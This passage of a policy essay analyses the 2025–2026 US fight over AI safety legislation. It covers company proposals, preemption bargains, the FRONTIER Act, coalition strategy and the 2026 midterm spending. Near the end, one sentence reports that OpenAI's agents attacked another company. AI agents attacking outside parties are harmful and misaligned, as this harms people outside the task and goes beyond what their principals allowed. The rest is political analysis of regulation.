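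On 9 September, Lehane (2026) made a stronger appeal in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessment, better cybersecurity and incident reports. He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December, and said states should keep legislating until Congress acted. He also wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development must slow or stop.

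Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. In it, Anthropic proposed testing the most capable models for catastrophic risks, bringing in outside evaluators and making developers accountable to the government. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the tests to be mandatory. He compared AI models to aeroplanes, which have to pass technical tests.

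This was much stricter than what Anthropic wanted in 2024, but the change fits what it said then. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic suggested that detailed rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once developers had established better practices, and it was asking for such rules less than two years later.

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for federal law, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

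1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or testers they license would check models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that its employees have.
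4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle would change the most, because it would give someone outside the company the legal power to stop a model. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points but doubts that the required risk reports and tests would constrain companies. He notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its own policy, so a company could treat the legal version as a formality.

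*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics thought they did too little. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

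### What they did about actual federal bills

Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills on the Senate floor in September 2026, Lau and colleagues report. The first, Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by its developer. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul objected because he feared that such a broad rule would cover search engines and medical software. He offered a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

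The second bill came from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it after a Republican objection (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Talks between the parties on a joint safety bill had also stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

A week before Kennedy's attempt, Lehane had written that OpenAI expected to support a bill that "materially raises the safety bar". He mentioned several serious proposals in Congress but named none. An endorsement might not have helped Kennedy, since Paul could block him alone and had his own objections. But a switch that the developer itself controls would burden OpenAI or Anthropic very little, so backing the bill would have been an easy way to go from calling for legislation in general to supporting a specific bill.

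OpenAI had come closer to naming a federal text it would support in July, when Lehane wrote that many provisions in a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were "thoughtful and worthy of support". But that draft included preemption, so an ally can learn little from the praise about whether OpenAI would accept the safety rules without preemption.

In November, Amodei asked Congress to pass three named bills intended to keep advanced chips, or the machines that make them, away from China. Anthropic's safety-focused allies may well want such laws, since a larger American lead would leave more room to slow down, but the laws would restrict Anthropic's foreign rivals rather than Anthropic. The company has also drafted a federal safety bill, which angered safety advocates when it leaked.

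Anthropic's best record on a specific safety bill is still its endorsement of California's SB 53 before the final vote. OpenAI's is its late request to make the same law stricter. Neither company has yet been the deciding supporter of a federal law that could stop one of its own models. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, so the companies should soon have more bills to support or oppose.

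### Whether the rules would burden smaller rivals

Critics close to the White House say that AI companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is one version of this argument. It has a respected precedent in Bruce Yandle's account of bootleggers, who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day.

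The usual reply is that the laws exempt most small companies. SB 1047 applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and most of SB 53's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047 would largely exempt "smaller players", and Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a "handful" of well-funded laboratories. These thresholds would exempt a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model.

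The reply is less convincing for companies just above them. If complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $70 billion but 3.3% for one that takes in $600 million. Exempting small developers can also weaken a law. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

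The companies' behaviour in 2024 also counts against the charge that the leading AI companies use safety laws to burden smaller competitors. If SB 1047 had favoured the leaders, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed it, but all three resisted it. Anthropic asked for looser enforcement and a higher threshold for treating a small developer's modified version of a large model as a new model, changes that would have made compliance easier for its competitors.

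The newer proposals raise a different worry, about competition among the largest companies, which exempting small companies wouldn't resolve. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and its closest rival finishes an equally capable one in April. If the law makes developers wait 90 days before using any new frontier model in research, both wait and the leader stays three months ahead. But if the wait applies only to a model more capable than any before it, the leader waits until April while the rival can use its model immediately, so the lead disappears. Amodei has suggested a wait for models with "significantly greater capabilities", but hasn't settled whether that means greater than the same company's last model or greater than everyone's.

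## The bargain over state AI laws and the rival coalition with people harmed now

Safety advocates who want a frontier safety law could look for allies other than AI companies. In autumn 2025 two writers urged them to bargain with the technology investors and officials who had been fighting them. Others think advocates should join the parents, workers and researchers who object to what AI is doing now. Doing both would be hard, because the bargain would give up state laws that protect those people.

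### The trade that Ball and Leicht proposed

Dean Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and thought the states were passing too many AI laws. On 2 October 2025 he published a draft federal law, which Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* explains. It would bar states for three years from passing laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or compulsory disclosure. In return, companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Developers of widely used chatbots would have to publish how they want their models to behave and what they change for children.

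Ball's proposal would have left people harmed by AI with some protection, because general state laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still have applied. The suits that states later brought against OpenAI under consumer law could presumably have gone ahead. But states could not have responded to the deaths alleged in those suits by passing a new law on how chatbots must treat suicidal users. The freeze on such state laws would have ended after three years, while the federal duties would have stayed in force.

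Anton Leicht backed the idea a week later in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, but doubted that safety advocates would risk their existing alliances for a federal copy of California's SB 53. He thought they would need at least light testing of models before release, or rules that apply to the biggest developers as companies. In exchange, the advocates would have to keep the usual provisions on present harms out of the bill and accept preemption that reached beyond frontier safety.

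Leicht also wanted the two sides to prepare the deal in private. Safety groups that risked losing partners over the deal could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they weren't fighting it. Working privately might well be the only way to get such a deal through Congress, but the people about to lose their state laws would be the last to hear about it, and they would hear it from groups they considered allies.

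### Why Leicht thought both camps were running out of time

Leicht expected that voters would start caring about AI and that this would hurt safety advocates. Voters notice lost jobs and harm to children, and politicians respond to what voters notice. A union that wants a law on jobs has no reason to add a clause about catastrophic risk if a simpler law would satisfy its members. The old dispute between safety advocates and people who want AI to advance faster would then matter less.

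Leicht thought that if safety advocates added clauses on frontier AI to larger bills about children or jobs, legislators would cut those clauses first. Legislators cut many lines from a bill before a vote, and a line stays in if somebody with influence insists on it. He saw little reason to expect a child-safety group to risk its own bill for the frontier clause if dropping it would win the industry's support.

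He also feared Leading the Future, the political fund that opposes AI regulation. Its staff could call congressional offices, mention its $100 million and name the safety groups they would rather the member didn't meet. He thought this threat might work against safety groups, whose cause is less popular, but wouldn't work against unions or child-safety groups, because voters care too much about their causes. Those groups might even stop inviting safety advocates to their meetings so that the industry wouldn't spend money against them too.

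The "tech right", Leicht's term for the investors and officials around Trump, also had reasons to settle. It influenced AI policy mainly because few voters were paying attention, and it brought the Republican party money and expertise but no large group of voters. In his follow-up essay, Leicht suggested that David Sacks attacked safety advocates partly because no Republican senator belonged to their camp, so the attacks started no fight inside the party. If voters turned against AI, populists who understood it less might push the tech right out, and Leicht thought they would make worse policy by the safety camp's standards too.

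That last claim is one of Leicht's weaker ones. It depends on whether slowing AI down in general makes people safer. He doubts that it does, but many safety advocates believe it, and for them a populist who obstructs the industry for the wrong reasons may still be useful.

### What the deal would be worth

People discussed this "grand bargain" in October 2025 at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for people from all sides of AI policy. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht recalls that few people he met there would have refused to enact it if they could. The people he met were less sure that the other side would deal honestly.

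A reader of Hyperdimensional thought Ball's offer was badly unbalanced. In the reader's view, safety advocates would get a federal version of SB 53, which would add little because the leading companies weren't going to leave California. Their opponents would get relief from many state laws, and forgiveness for years of attacks that would probably resume anyway. The reader suggested adding a properly funded federal institute to test AI models. Ball answered that he would happily fund one, but not in the same bill.

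Whether the deal is worth taking depends on what happens without it. In an invented example, existing state laws are worth 5 to the safety side, and states would add laws worth another 3 over the next three years. The federal law on offer is worth 7 but would override both the existing and the future state laws, worth 8 in total, so the safety side loses 1 by accepting. Suppose, though, that without a deal there is a one in eight chance that Congress will override the state laws anyway and give nothing in return. The state laws are then worth only 7 on average, and the deal breaks even. If the federal law only copied existing state laws, and so was worth 5, that chance would have to be three in eight for the deal to break even.

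So a safety advocate who expects federal preemption soon should want a deal, while one who thinks state AI laws are secure should hold out for better terms. Much of the argument between Leicht and the larger safety groups depends on how likely each side thinks early preemption is.

The promise of peace is harder to enforce than the exchange of preemption for safety rules. Congress can put both into one law, so neither side has to trust the other to deliver its half. But a law can't stop Leading the Future from attacking safety-minded candidates at the next election, or from lobbying to weaken the federal rules once states have lost the power to replace them. Leicht acknowledges this fear, saying safety advocates see themselves as the frog in the fable, which carries a scorpion across a river and gets stung. He asks the tech right to ease off first, or at least to show that its attacks would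 end if safety advocates changed their behaviour.

### Preemption in Congress

By the time Ball wrote, Congress had rejected preemption that offered nothing in return. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into Trump's budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Senators removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this a clear rejection of the ban. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the ban, attributes its failure to bad drafting and the awkward effort to fit it into budget rules. Leicht adds that the tech right stopped fighting for the ban once the issue became prominent and defeat looked likely. The vote therefore probably exaggerates how many senators would oppose a better-drafted version.

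Supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again. In December 2025 Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) says the order drew threats of legal challenges and had stalled in the courts by the following June.

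On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It came close to the trade Leicht had described. For three years, states would be barred from regulating how companies develop AI models, but could still regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the federal rules would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, defined in the draft as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage.

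The safety side would also have gained things that no state law then in force provided. Licensed auditors would have checked the developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, $100 million a year for three years. These terms were much closer to what Ball's reader had asked for than Ball's own proposal.

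But the audits and disclosure rules would have expired after three years, along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them. Ball's proposal had no audits, but its disclosure rules would have been permanent. The draft would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, though state attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules. It would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data.

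The line between developing a model and using it might also have been hard to draw. A law requiring chatbots to show suicidal users a helpline number seems to regulate use, while a law against training chatbots to keep children talking seems to regulate development, even though both protect the same children.

### The revolt against the draft

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, the head of the AFL-CIO union federation, who welcomed serious AI regulation but called any attempt to restrict states unacceptable. Safety groups also objected. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said losing state laws would be a "generational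 mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control over AI, but opposed it because states did far more for child safety and consumers.

Steinhauser's group exists because of the dangers of advanced AI, and he was turning down a federal law on those dangers partly to protect state laws that mattered to his allies. This was loyal to them, and it may also have been sensible by his own priorities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, published in July, Bullock (2026), a legal scholar who follows AI legislation, objected to the draft on safety grounds. He called it the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it do more harm than good as written, and he wanted Congress to fix it.

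Leicht liked the draft and was dismayed by the campaign against it. He described advertisements from Carson's group that ignored the safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, including one that ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He said safety groups risked acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat". He doubted that the bill would have passed even without the campaign, but feared that politicians willing to try new compromises on safety would now expect the same treatment.

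Carson's group was betting that the offer would improve if it waited, at the risk that somebody else would take it first. The same month, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the White House was discussing a different package with senators. Congress would block state AI laws for three years and pass the Kids Online Safety Act, along with a law against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and faces, and online age checks. The package would give child-safety campaigners and performers something in return for preemption, but apparently nothing to frontier safety advocates, who Leicht had warned could lose their place in the deal.

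### The FRONTIER Act

The draft was then split into smaller bills, because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. By mid-September it had not yet had a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

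The easy parts seem to have advanced without the safety part, as Leicht had predicted. But the FRONTIER Act went to a different committee with its own calendar, and its subject was closely tied to preemption, the most disputed part of the draft. None of the eleven bills had reached the House floor either, and Obernolte still hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December.

After the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her new version would override only state laws that were less strict than the federal one. States could then treat the federal law as a minimum standard, whereas Carson had complained in June that Congress was turning a minimum into a maximum. The new version would also require more incident reports, and add disclosures and audits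 for AI systems that help build their successors.

The safety groups that refused the June draft seem to have been right that the terms would improve. But Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Nobody can yet say whether holding out was a mistake. It was if, for example, the new text is twice as good as the old one but only a third as likely to become law.

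### Allying with people harmed now

In *We are fighting a shared battle*, Gideon Futerman attributes present and future harms to the same concentrated power, which gives the people fighting that power a reason to join forces. Stephen Casper offers a more practical reason. He expects laws on present harms to build a bureaucracy that could later restrain worse ones.

This alliance has an advantage over one with AI companies because, at the critical moment, its members would be asking someone else to show restraint. A parent whose child has died would not lose a trillion-dollar lead by supporting a pause, and neither would a union of office workers, who may want a pause for their own reasons.

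People who campaign against AI's current harms don't always want to ally with safety advocates. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a paper about the harms of language models replied that the letter distracted from what companies were already doing to workers and to people harmed by biased systems. But they also called for rules that would force companies to be open about their training data and systems, which a safety advocate could have supported without settling the argument about the future.

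It is less clear whether these partners would defend a frontier safety clause if dropping it would help their own bill pass. Suppose a child-safety group values its bill at 10 and the frontier clause inside it at 1. The bill has a 50% chance of passing with the clause and a 60% chance without it. Keeping the clause is worth 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 to the group, and dropping it is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The group therefore drops the clause, without having been dishonest. It would keep the clause only if it valued the clause at 2 or more.

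The safety side can change that answer if it can still withhold something. If the bill's chances would fall back to 50% when the safety side leaves, dropping the clause is worth only 5 to the child-safety group, so the group should keep the clause. An AI company's ally needs the same kind of leverage. Sympathy matters too, but the safety side can't rely on it in the last week of a negotiation.

So far, the coalition has mostly shown that it can block proposals. It helped defeat the ten-year ban, and its members opposed the June draft together. Leicht points out that this is the easy part, because preemption threatened the laws that each member cared about most. To pass a law, the partners have to agree on what it should include and what they are willing to give up.

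A little evidence suggests that some would help. In September 2024 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk that did almost nothing for actors or women in particular, but they didn't have to give up a bill of their own to do so. The eight states suing OpenAI may provide a better test, because they want both protection for children and limits on self-improving models. If OpenAI offers a large payment and a safer product for teenagers in return for dropping the demand for limits, the attorneys general's response will show how much they care about those limits.

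The people harmed now should ask the same question about safety advocates. Under Leicht's bargain, safety groups would have accepted a freeze on state laws about discrimination and mental health in exchange for a federal law on frontier AI. The larger groups turned down such a trade in June 2026, to their credit, but the draft would have given them only three years of safety rules. A permanent law that could stop a dangerous model would be much more tempting, and anyone who believes that existential risk outweighs everything else would have a reason to accept that trade.

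### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

A coalition would be bad for people harmed now if talk of extinction made the public care less about them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

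People who read about AI catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one AI risk means worrying less about another. The researchers also registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

The experiments are weaker evidence about Congress. Participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, and they could worry about two problems at once without giving anything up. A committee chair with time for one hearing has to choose. The experiments also found that people worried much more about present harms than about existential risk, whatever they had read. This supports Leicht's view that a frontier safety clause would have fewer defenders than the rest of a bill, even though concern for one problem doesn't displace concern for the other.

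### The 2026 midterms

Leicht had advised both camps not to stake their plans on the midterms. Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, spent heavily anyway. The table uses the totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, from the days after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
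| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The spending totals vary by source. Public First reported its own figure. The writer Molly White's tracker counted only $79 million from all AI funds, but it left out state contests such as the Florida governor's race, in which Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Hashim and Irwin's mid-October count for Leading the Future, $28.4 million, was also far below $54 million, and late spending can't easily explain the gap. Anthropic's corporate money isn't supposed to be part of Public First's election spending, because the company gave it to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not go to elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

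Leading the Future's record of 41 wins is less impressive than it looks. A fund that backed 40 candidates who were certain to win and eight who all lost would still have a success rate of 83%. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a WIRED report that the fund spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by the AI funds had gone to contested general elections.

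The two networks had fought hardest in the primaries, where they spent $50.7 million, including $21.3 million on Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending on that race went largely toward deciding which supporter of AI safety would win the nomination. Leading the Future may still have frightened other candidates, which was probably its aim.

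If so, the fear didn't last. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, in a state Trump had won by 18 points, to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Byron Donalds won in Florida with the fund's help, but he had supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

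Public First had mixed results too. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a House seat after the network spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also won. But Public First also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who then lost the general election in a district redrawn to help his party (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost.

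### How Leicht's forecasts held up

He was right that voters would start to care. By election day, two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. He was also right that money would buy less as attention grew. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, said in the syndicated story NDTV Profit carried that members of Congress would fear voters on AI much more than the industry's spending.

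So far Leicht looks wrong that safety advocates would lose their place in the debate. Two authors of state AI laws are going to Congress, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Jon Ossoff, who won his Senate race in Georgia, spoke of human extinction in his victory speech. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company four months earlier, so some voters may have come to see loss of control as a present problem. Leicht had doubted that such warning shots would be enough, and he may be right, since none of this has yet produced a federal law.

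His fear that the fund would isolate safety groups is harder to check, because outsiders can't see which calls a congressional office ignores. In mid-2026 Leicht wrote that party leaders were telling members not to take a position on AI, and that candidates were avoiding the subject because every race where AI money was spent turned into a fight about AI. He blamed both networks.

The results may also have less to do with AI than either network would like. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and found that most voters disliked his tariffs and his decision to attack Iran. Graham might have lost even if no one had mentioned data centers, since Democrats were winning in many places where they usually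 lose.

Yet more than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Both findings can be true, because an issue can matter to voters without being the most important one. The ballot measures are clearer evidence because they didn't involve candidates running with or against Trump. But they were about data centers, and a vote against one over electricity bills doesn't show whether the voter thinks the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. That voter might accept the same model running in another state.

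Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Trahan's new version would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Trump has promised never to "stifle" AI. If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators, 11 more than the Democrats have, and 290 representatives, 31 more than they have.
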